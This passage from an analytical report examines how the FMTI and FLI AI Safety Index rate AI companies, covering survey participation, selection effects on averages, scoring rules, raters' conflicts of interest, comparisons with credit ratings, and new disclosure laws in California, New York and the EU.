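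An F in the FLI Index doesn't show whether a company answered the survey. In July 2026, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral hadn't answered it and got an F overall, but Meta and Z.ai had answered and still got an F for Existential Safety. CDP's automatic F suits an organisation that takes its evidence from a questionnaire. FLI's staff can learn a good deal about a silent company from public documents, so an automatic F would make their grades less informative. FLI could still borrow the idea of a separate mark by printing "no survey response" beside a grade.

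### Who took part and who declined

Fourteen of the 19 companies that the FMTI team invited sent reports for the 2024 edition. Bommasani and colleagues give the response rate as 74% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The team invited more companies in 2025, which explains some of the fall, but the number of reports also halved, from 14 to seven. All seven companies that reported in 2025 had also done so in 2024.

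Of the 16 companies that sent nothing, the team scored six because of their importance to the industry. It chose Anthropic and xAI for their advanced models, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image generation and Mistral to represent Europe. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten companies that got no score. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI didn't reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

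Whether a company that sent no report was scored therefore depended on how much the team wanted it in the index. The team published a score of 14 for xAI but none for Apple or Nvidia. Microsoft and Stability AI had sent reports in 2024, and readers of the 2025 edition can't tell whether either company has become more or less open since.

Wan and colleagues give three of the reasons they heard, without naming the companies:

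- One company said it doesn't see itself as an AI developer.
- Another said this type of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.
- A third said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

If the first company is right, the team should take it off the list, although the team had contacted it as a developer of foundation models. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points in 2025, and the first three had the highest scores of all. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks.

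The third reason is more believable, since a report has to cover 100 indicators and pass through several departments. But a busy company can correct a first draft written by the rater, as Anthropic did in 2025. Correcting a draft takes less work than writing one, though the company still has to find someone to do it.

Participation in FLI's survey has grown since the first edition:

| Edition | Answered | Didn't answer |
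|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 of 6: xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | 3 of 7: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8, including Google DeepMind and xAI | 3 companies |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), three of the four companies in the last column of the first row (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) pointed FLI to documents they had already published, while the fourth, OpenAI, decided not to support the project. Cumming gives the number of companies that answered in December 2025 but doesn't name them. xAI must have been one, because FLI says July 2026 was the first time xAI failed to respond. Google DeepMind must have been another, because it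 relied on earlier answers in 2026 and had given none in the first two editions.

FLI's Max Tegmark told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part, and that the higher response "shows that they care". That may be true, but FLI also made the survey much easier to answer. The first edition had 85 questions in seven categories, from cybersecurity to current harms. The July 2025 edition had 34, concentrated on topics where companies published little. The FMTI team made its questions stricter over a similar period and received half as many reports. The two projects differ in too many other ways to prove that workload caused the difference in participation, but a rater that wants more answers should try a shorter survey before concluding that companies don't care.

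### How missing companies change the average

The seven companies that sent reports for the 2025 FMTI scored 95, 72, 66, 41, 39, 35 and 31, an average of 54. The six that didn't scored 46, 32, 26, 18, 14 and 14, an average of 25. The average across all 13 was 17 points lower than the 2024 average of 58. It would have been four points lower if the team had again scored only the companies that sent reports.

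Following the same companies from one year to the next gives a better idea of what happened:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of those that sent reports in both years | 56 | 54 |
| The two that sent a report only in 2024 (Anthropic and Mistral) | 53 | 32 |

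The average score fell 17 points from 2024 to 2025. The nine companies scored in both years lost six points on average, and the other 11 points of the fall came from changes in which companies were scored. Five companies that averaged a little over 60 in 2024 weren't in the 2025 edition, and four newcomers that sent no reports averaged 21.5.

Even the six points don't measure lost transparency alone, because the team had also rewritten most of its indicators. The averages for the seven regular participants also combine very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five lost 12 on average. The last row combines Mistral's loss of 37 points with Anthropic's loss of five.

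The team had good reason to include the six companies. Without them, the average of 54 would have covered only companies willing to fill in the form, and the public would have learned nothing about xAI or DeepSeek. But the 2024 average did cover only willing companies, so comparing it with the 2025 average suggests a steeper decline than the evidence supports. Wan and colleagues mark the seven participants in their list of companies and compare the two groups separately, but treat all 13 alike in the rest of their analysis. A rater could prevent most misunderstandings by publishing two averages each year, one for participants and one for all companies.

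### Whether silence lowers a score

The gap between 54 and 25 may overstate how much not sending a report lowers a company's score. Part of the gap probably reflects new disclosures, but companies that refuse to send a report may also be more secretive in general, and would then have scored lower however the team gathered its evidence.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something the team could find for itself, such as the model's weights, its terms of use or a log of changes. Writing a report should make little difference to these indicators. Companies that wrote reports still satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.5 for companies that did not. The gap was 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index.

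The comparison on those six indicators shows that the two groups already differed in what they published, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 29-point gap to the missing reports. General secrecy would explain more than half the gap if the six indicators were typical of the rest, but they probably aren't. A company might publish its terms of use, which protect it in court, while keeping its training data secret.

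The gap was widest in the upstream domain, where companies that sent no report earned roughly 3.5 points, about a quarter of the 14 earned by those that did. In each of the other two domains, they earned a little over half as many points. (Wan and colleagues' wording implies that the percentages are shares of the indicators, but the published averages fit only if they are ratios between the groups.) Not sending a report should therefore affect a company's score less when a rater grades published policies than when it asks what a training run cost.

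A company can score fairly well without writing a report. Anthropic didn't write one, but its 46 points put it fourth, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all did. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't, one for its bug bounty and one for its policy on keeping and deleting user data. Companies that sent reports also left some questions unanswered. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

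Anthropic didn't write a report, but it engaged at length with the team after seeing its draft scores. Wan and colleagues say they can't tell whether it put more or less effort into the index than the year before. DeepSeek also responded to its draft. These two companies averaged 39 points, and the other four without reports averaged 18. The team also thanks named staff at Mistral and xAI for their engagement but doesn't describe it. Given these differences, it would be more useful to distinguish companies that wrote a report, companies that corrected the rater's draft and companies that did neither than to divide them into participants and non-participants.

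In the FLI Index, silence seems to have cost even less. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in July 2025, with a C+ overall and an A- for Information Sharing, although Anthropic hadn't answered the survey. Anthropic had also come first in 2024 after merely pointing to public documents. Seven companies appear in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions, and some changed their minds about answering in between:

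| Company | Answered in July 2025? | Answered in July 2026? | Score in July 2025 | Score in July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
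| xAI | Yes | No | 1.23 | 0.65 | -0.58 |

The three companies that started answering the survey gained 0.18 on average, the same as the three that answered both times or neither time. If answering raised scores a lot, the first group should have gained more. With so few companies, the comparison can't rule out a small effect, and FLI changed some indicators and reviewers between the two editions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that companies can get a much better grade just by filling in the survey.

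xAI is the obvious exception. It was the only one of the seven to stop answering and the only one whose score fell. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it dropped from fourth place to seventh. But the Future of Life Institute gives other reasons for its poor grade. Its tests for dangerous capabilities had large gaps, including no data on whether its models could help with AI research. It also had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model.

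The comparison with July 2025 also suggests several causes. xAI's grade for Current Harms fell from a D+ to an F, but that domain covers benchmark results, incidents and military use, which are barely covered in the survey. Its grade for Governance & Accountability fell from a C- to an F. Not answering the survey may have mattered more there, since FLI's 2025 evidence on xAI's whistleblowing policy had come from the survey.

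FLI also reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Since FLI asks about safety teams in its survey, a company that has a good team but didn't answer could look the same to reviewers as a company with no team. xAI could have answered, so this doesn't make the criticism unfair, but "no evidence" is a weaker finding than "no team". FLI's grades would be easier to interpret if it said which criticisms rest on a missing answer.

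Meta's rise has other explanations too. It moved from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026, partly because xAI fell behind it. FLI credits Meta with a safety framework that describes risks in more detail, and with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Its grade for Safety Frameworks has risen from a D+ in July 2025 to a C-, and reviewers could have awarded that grade from the published document alone.

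The survey may have helped Meta in Governance & Accountability, where its grade rose from a D- to a D+ over the same period. In 2025 reviewers had only public fragments of its whistleblowing policy, and by 2026 they also had Meta's survey answers. But FLI moved its lobbying indicator out of that domain between the two grades, which could also have raised Meta's grade.

Answering does little to raise the grade of a company whose other evidence is weak. Z.ai, for example, has answered in at least three of the four editions and has never received a grade above D.

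### Scoring the survey response itself

FLI has rewarded companies for answering since its first edition but has changed the method. In 2024 it lowered a company's grade for Transparency & Communication by "one grade step" if the company hadn't engaged with the survey. It told reviewers about the penalty and advised them not to count participation again.

FLI didn't define a grade step precisely. Elsewhere in the 2024 report, it treats a third of a step as a third of a point, which would make the penalty one point in the domain and 0.17 overall. If a step instead meant the difference between a C and a C-, the penalty was 0.3 points in the domain and 0.05 overall. It is also unclear whether companies that only pointed to public documents counted as having engaged.

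These details could have decided who led the domain. xAI came first with 2.23 and Zhipu AI second with 2.17, while Anthropic scored 1.63 after the penalty. A one-point penalty would have moved Anthropic from first place to third, while a 0.3-point penalty would not have changed its rank.

The Future of Life Institute later replaced the penalty with an indicator in the Information Sharing domain. In its July 2025 evidence sheet, the entry for each company is either "None" or "Survey response submitted", with a link to the response. A company that answered three questions would have the same entry as one that answered all 34, although reviewers could open the link and see the difference.

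The indicator has less potential weight than it used to because its domain grew from six indicators in July 2025 to ten in July 2026. If reviewers weighed all the indicators equally and gave an A (4.0) for answering and an F (0) for not answering, answering in 2026 would add 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4 to the domain score and 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. The same calculation for July 2025 gives an overall gain of about 0.11.

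Even 0.07 can change a letter grade when a company is close to a boundary. On these assumptions, answering would have raised xAI from an F (0.65) to a D- (0.72). Meta would have dropped from a D+ (1.32) to a D (1.25) without its answer. Answering would also have moved Alibaba Cloud (0.87) ahead of Z.ai (0.88), but Mistral would have stayed last.

However, reviewers don't have to weigh indicators equally, and the July 2025 results show that they didn't score an unanswered survey as an F with equal weight. If they had, Anthropic, which didn't answer, would have averaged 5 × 4.3 ÷ 6 = 3.58, a B+, even with a perfect A+ (4.3) on the other five indicators. Anthropic got an A-, so reviewers must have given the survey less weight than the other indicators or not counted silence as an F. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both got a B for Information Sharing, although only OpenAI had answered the survey.

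A reasonable case for the indicator is that a company that answers 35 questions for publication has shared information, which the domain is supposed to measure, and that a small reward may persuade others to do the same. FLI also mentioned OpenAI's thorough answers as one reason the company placed second in July 2025. But the indicator also measures willingness to cooperate with one particular rater. A company that put the same information on its own website would inform the public just as well but would still show "None" in that row.

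The indicator also partly rewards companies twice for answering, because reviewers already use the answers as evidence. If FLI wants to keep an incentive, the fixed penalty from 2024 was better in one respect, because anyone who knows its size can remove it from the grade. Nobody outside the panel can calculate how much a discretionary weight contributed. The simplest solution would be to leave participation out of the grade and list it in the main table, where a company that didn't answer would still have to explain itself to journalists and customers.

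### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the FLI Index, with an overall score of 0.33. FLI's selection rules call for at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral was the only European company in the July 2026 edition. FLI said Mistral had ignored repeated requests to answer the survey.

Mistral told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that FLI's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts. Businesses can download Mistral's models, adapt them and build in the safety controls they need, so Mistral argues that much of the responsibility for safe use lies with the customer. It also argues that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everybody. Neither article quotes Mistral on why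 it didn't answer the survey.

The objection has some force. One of FLI's indicators covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company that lets anyone download the model can hardly prevent this. In 2024 reviewers criticised Meta for releasing its models openly because people could strip out the safeguards. The three Chinese companies in the July 2026 edition also make open models, and they too finished in the bottom half.

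But that indicator is only one of nine in Current Harms. With equal weights, changing it from an F to an A would add 4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to Mistral's overall score, which would still be below DeepSeek's 0.47. Open models also don't have to do badly in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for Current Harms, while Mistral got an F.

Mistral could follow most of FLI's recommendations and still release open models. FLI wants it to publish a full safety framework, describe its governance and explain how it would keep very advanced AI under control. A company with open models arguably has more reason to test for dangerous capabilities before release, because it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

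Mistral's low scores in the FMTI are also hard to blame on a bias against openness. In 2025, developers of open flagship models averaged 50 points and developers of closed ones averaged 35. Mistral scored 18 that year, but for Medium 3, which it hadn't released openly. In 2024 it had chosen the open Mistral 7B for its report and scored 55. A company that doesn't send a report can't choose which model the rater scores, and for Mistral that choice may have mattered more than any single answer.

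FLI could take the objection seriously without excusing Mistral's silence. It could let companies mark a question as unsuitable for open models if they explain what they do instead, such as giving customers tested safety filters or instructions for monitoring use. Reviewers could then judge the alternative. For companies that don't reply, FLI's staff could look for the same information in the model's documentation, since businesses that download the model need those instructions too.

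## Staying independent of the companies whose help is needed

A company that answers a rater's questions this year can refuse next year. The rater would then have to find the evidence itself or leave the company out, so it has a reason to keep the company happy. It might accept a vague answer, drop a question the company dislikes or describe a low score more gently in the press release. The company doesn't have to threaten to withdraw, because both sides know taking part is voluntary.

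A company's influence over a rater depends on what happens if the company refuses to help. The FMTI team scored six of the 16 companies that sent no report in 2025, and most of them did badly. A company that expects the same result gains little by refusing. The other ten got no score, so refusing did them no harm. A rater can remove much of this influence by announcing, before it asks for help, which companies it will score whether or not they help.

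The FMTI team had an incentive to be lenient, but some of what it did in 2025 suggests that it wasn't. According to Wan and colleagues, the team wrote its new indicators between January and March and had outside reviewers check them by April. It invited companies only in late April, so no company could make its participation depend on the questions. Five of the seven companies that sent reports then scored lower than in 2024. However, the team already knew from earlier editions which questions companies found difficult.

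A rater could test itself for leniency by having outsiders rescore a sample of answers from both participants and non-participants. If the outsiders lowered participants' scores more than non-participants', that would suggest the rater had been lenient towards participants. The outsiders would probably recognise some companies from their answers, but they wouldn't need those companies' cooperation the following year.

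Working from published documents doesn't guarantee independence either. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Partnership on AI reviewed 13 model providers by reading more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. That method relies little on companies' cooperation, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded Partnership on AI in 2016.

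### Criteria changed after talks with companies

Wan and colleagues say they made two changes to the 2025 indicators "based in part on dialogue with companies". First, they ask companies for only the most important items on a list, and at least 19 of the 100 indicators are limited to a top five. Second, they give a point to a company that lacks the information but names the supplier that holds it, or that clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

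In the same edition, the team made other indicators stricter or asked about things it hadn't covered before:

| Change in 2025 | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for the top five data sources | Easier | Companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition |
| Accept "we don't have this, but our supplier does" | Easier | Not reported separately |
| Require published code and prompts before calling an evaluation reproducible | Harder | Companies earned 3 of 39 points |
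| Ask which capabilities the company specifically trained for | Harder | 7 of 13 companies earned the point |
| Ask how far the training data overlaps with the test questions | New | No company earned the point |

The top-five limit looks like a fair correction. A model may learn from millions of websites, and companies had disclosed nothing on several topics when the team asked for everything. Readers can't compare companies on a question that every company fails. The limit didn't make high scores easy, since only IBM disclosed its licensed data sources.

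Still, ranking sources by volume can leave out the ones that matter most. A collection of pirated books might be too small to make a company's top five but still lead to a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues were also lenient about how companies decided which sources were largest. The team could keep the top-five limit and add a question about any source, whatever its size, that contains pirated or sensitive personal material.

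The rule on missing information is harder to defend. A company that rents computers from a supplier may not know how much electricity they used, and a score of zero would wrongly suggest that it was hiding the figure. Naming the supplier also tells the public whom to ask, but the public still doesn't learn how much electricity the company used. Companies also choose whether to sign confidentiality clauses, and rewarding a company for saying it signed one gives others less reason to negotiate better terms.

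The scores for usage data suggest that a company that says it lacks information can outscore one that publishes what it has. Writer earned all five points in that category and IBM earned four. Yet Wan and colleagues report that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and that IBM and Writer said they lacked information from the businesses that deploy theirs. Some of their points most likely came from the new rule. Anthropic earned only three points, although Wan and colleagues call it a leader on usage data because it published an analysis of a million conversations.

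The rule probably had little effect on the overall ranking. At most four of Writer's five usage-data points could have come from it, because the fifth is for Writer's own policy on keeping and deleting data. Without those four, Writer would have 68 points and still be second. The team also didn't accept every reference to a supplier. AI21 Labs pointed to its computing providers' sustainability programmes but earned only two of the nine computing points, one of them for naming the providers.

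The rule also favours companies that take part. It requires a statement that the company lacks the information, and few companies would publish such a statement unless a rater asked. The team was therefore less likely to find one when it wrote a report from public sources. The team could correct for this by marking these indicators "information held by someone else" and leaving them out of the total.

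Readers could more easily tell corrections from concessions if raters published the changes companies requested, including those they rejected. A company's request can be valid, but readers should know if a rater accepted every request that would make the index easier to score well on and none that would make it harder.

### Conflicts of interest on the rater's side

Kevin Klyman, one of four equal lead contributors to the 2025 FMTI paper, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies he had helped to score. The index came out two months later. Wan and colleagues disclose his move on the paper's first page, where they say that the team had finalised all scores before he joined Google, that he had no part in the project afterwards and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

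The team's timeline is consistent with this account but too imprecise to confirm it. Companies responded to their draft scores in August and September, and the next stage, which began with finalising the scores, ran from September to December. The team could have settled the scores by the end of September and spent the remaining months on the paper and the release. Stanford HAI's December announcement of the results still lists Klyman as an author, though this may only credit his earlier work.

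The disclosure also leaves out when he and Google began discussing the job. Someone who hopes to join a company has a conflict of interest before starting work there. Nothing suggests that Google benefited. Its score fell by six points from 2024, which was the median change among the nine companies scored in both years. But a better rule would require team members to stop scoring a company as soon as they start talking to it about a job.

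Bommasani's review was independent of Google, but he is one of the index's leaders, so he had more reason than an outside reviewer to want the scores to stand. Wan and colleagues also disclose that he was one of the 13 people who wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That role matters most for their finding that companies that signed the code (counting xAI, which signed only part of it) scored 11.2 points higher on average. Without IBM, the difference would be about four points, and the team doesn't think the code had yet made companies more transparent.

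The team lists other ties to companies. Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google until 2012, advised Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which isn't in the index. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020. The Stanford centres that host the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships didn't affect the results.

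Readers can check the scores themselves, because the team publishes the evidence and justification for each one. Anyone who suspects that IBM got 95 points because of its partnership with Stanford can read IBM's answers and rescore them. This is better protection than a declaration, though few people will check 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues also published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Journal reviewers can question the method, but they wouldn't normally rescore 1,300 answers.

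The team let each company check its finished report. In 2025, it also sent companies the public release materials a few days before publication, as a "professional courtesy". This gives companies time to prepare a response and to object to the wording of headlines that journalists may repeat. A rater that offers this courtesy should accept only factual corrections at that stage and publish a list of any it makes.

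The Future of Life Institute (FLI) separates the staff who deal with the companies from the panel that grades them. It says it chose the panel members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Its report gives their positions and awards but, unlike the FMTI paper, doesn't list their funding, investments and past work for AI companies, so readers have to trust that FLI asked the right questions about conflicts.

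FLI keeps individual grades confidential, which protects the reviewers. An academic who gives a company an F may later want research funding from it or want it to hire a student. But confidentiality also means that nobody outside FLI could tell if one reviewer always graded a particular company generously. FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without saying who gave them. Readers could then see serious disagreements, although in a domain with few reviewers a company might guess who gave the lowest grade.

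### When the rater is also a campaigner

Some critics have the opposite worry, that FLI is too hostile to AI companies to grade them fairly. Axios notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that panel members including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share its concerns. When FLI released the July 2026 index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

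One of the 37 indicators covers whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which FLI organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. A company can reject that ban and still test its models carefully. Another indicator covers whether a company answered FLI's survey. If reviewers weighed all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, these two could change a company's overall score by up to 0.14 points. That is enough to change a letter grade but not to explain the large gap between Anthropic and xAI.

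A strict panel mostly lowers every company's grades, which affects headlines about how many companies failed more than it affects the ranking. The ranking could still favour companies whose leaders talk the way FLI does. One indicator covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and FLI criticises Mistral's leaders for downplaying them. Readers who don't think these risks are serious will think Mistral lost credit for an opinion, though a reviewer who does will consider that fair.

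Comparing raters with different views is a reasonable check if they collected their evidence separately. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic's safety framework first, but this only weakly confirms FLI's grade, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for that domain and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence. The FMTI uses different criteria and evidence, and it also put xAI and Mistral near the bottom in 2025. Those two companies sent the FMTI no report that year and didn't answer FLI's 2026 survey, so the raters may agree partly because neither company responded.

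FLI could reduce the suspicion of bias by dropping the indicator on its own statement, and it would lose little useful evidence about safety. It could also invite someone to the panel who knows the field well but thinks FLI exaggerates catastrophic risk. If that reviewer ranked the companies in much the same order, critics would find it harder to dismiss the index as campaigning.

### Evidence from credit ratings

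Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have faced a similar problem for much longer. An agency issues a *solicited* rating when a borrower asks for one, usually pays for it and supplies internal information. It issues an *unsolicited* rating on its own initiative, mostly from public information. If agencies are lenient toward borrowers that cooperate, solicited ratings should be higher than the borrowers deserve.

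*Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?* (Poon, 2003) compared Standard & Poor's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries between 1998 and 2000. Unsolicited ratings were lower, even after controlling for the firms' finances and their home countries' credit risk. But firms that hadn't asked for a rating also had weaker finances, which suggests an explanation other than bias, called *self-selection*. Strong firms expect a good rating, so they have more reason to ask for one. Solicited ratings would then be higher on average even if the agency treated every firm fairly.

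Researchers can compare firms with similar accounts, but a firm may know about strengths that its accounts don't show. Patrick Van Roy (2013) addressed this problem in *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings and If So, Why?*, a study of Asian banks rated by the agency Fitch. He also found that unsolicited ratings were lower, and self-selection didn't seem to explain the difference. He concluded that Fitch was more cautious when it had only public information.

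Unsolicited ratings can be lower than solicited ones even when the agency is unbiased. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia built a mathematical model of this in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (2014). In their model, borrowers pay for favourable ratings, so only unfavourable ones remain unsolicited, and these are still accurate. Agencies gain from issuing them because the prospect of an unfavourable rating makes other borrowers willing to pay higher fees.

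Whether dependence makes a rater lenient is easier to judge when the dependence changes. In 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but afterwards its ratings rose to about the same level. The increase was concentrated among bonds that would bring in higher fees or had weaker credit quality. Self-selection can't easily explain this, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

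This is the best evidence here that raters respond to such incentives, but it concerns money, and neither the FMTI nor FLI charges companies for a grade. Without a company's answers, they have more work to do and can cover less, but they don't lose their main income. Stanford's industry partnerships bring the FMTI somewhat closer to the credit-rating case, but Google and IBM don't pay the team for scores.

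The comparison with credit rating agencies fails in other ways too. Investors eventually learn whether a borrower repaid its debts, so a lenient agency can lose its reputation. No similar event shows that a B- for governance was too generous. Credit agencies can also use confidential information to raise a rating, while the FMTI team publishes the information that earns a company its points. A higher FMTI score for a company that cooperates may therefore reflect a real gain for the public.

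Van Roy's explanation probably applies best to AI companies. Much of the 2025 gap between companies that sent the FMTI team a report and those that didn't could exist because the team knew less about the second group. The size of the gap isn't evidence that the team favoured companies that helped it.

### What raters say cooperation achieves

Wan and colleagues say that repeated contact with companies led to longer discussions and "increased trust". Bommasani and colleagues expect an index to help people inside companies too, by setting concrete targets and supporting employees who want more disclosure. An engineer who asks to publish an energy figure has a better case if a competitor earned a point for it. The internal procedures some companies set up for their 2024 reports could also help them answer other outsiders.

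Tegmark makes a similar claim for FLI. He told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. This is plausible, since a company that has to answer 16 questions about its whistleblowing policy may notice what the policy lacks.

All these claims come from people who run the indices, and they have an interest in believing their work matters. Axios doesn't quote any company employee who confirms Tegmark's account. Trust also did little to keep companies in the FMTI, since half as many sent reports the year after the team's long discussions with them. Raters could collect better evidence by asking companies which policies they had changed because of a question, then checking the dates of the old and new versions.

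### What disclosure laws can replace

A company can ignore a rater's survey, but it can't ignore a disclosure law without risking a penalty. California, New York and the EU now require some of the information that raters used to request as a favour. All three also keep some of it from the public:

| Rules | What companies must publish | What goes only to regulators | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
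| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Reports of critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of the risks of using models internally | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and model reports, largely following California's approach | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
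| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and in some cases summaries of the safety framework and model reports | Full frameworks and model reports, serious incidents and, on request, technical details such as computation and energy use | Since 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or will be soon. For the July 2026 index, it gave reviewers the most relevant provisions of these laws as background for each domain, but told them not to treat the provisions as a marking scheme.

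California's full requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These include the largest American developers but probably not smaller ones such as Writer. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and why. A rater could score those explanations. A company that removes one paragraph about its defences against hackers is more open than one that removes most of its test results.

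The law also helps when raters can't verify what companies report. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may still make false statements, but they now risk these penalties as well as a bad grade.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027. Until then, a rater that wants incident information from a company covered by the act has to ask the company for it. After that, most of this information will go to the state.

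The EU act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the voluntary code. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the act's other duties, and companies that don't sign have to show it another way. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the FMTI had signed in full and xAI had signed in part. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

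Wan and colleagues expect the training-data summary to raise scores from 2026, and they wrote their 2025 indicators to match the categories in the EU's template. A law could add most here, because in 2025 companies earned only 15% of the points for describing their data. The code does less to inform the public about computation and energy use, because it only encourages companies to consider publishing that documentation, which otherwise goes to regulators or business customers.

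The rules already seem to affect what companies write. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, which matches a risk named in the EU code. Raters can grade such documents without asking anyone, so they depend less on goodwill. Once the law requires every large company to have a framework, publishing one no longer sets a company apart, and raters should give credit for what the framework contains.

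Much of FLI's survey would still depend on voluntary answers. California requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, but it doesn't require them to publish the full whistleblowing policy that FLI asks about. Developers send their summaries of internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so outsiders still have to ask how a company monitors models that only its staff can use. Developers' public reports must describe the role of outside testers, but they don't have to include everything FLI asks about who paid those testers or what the testers may publish.
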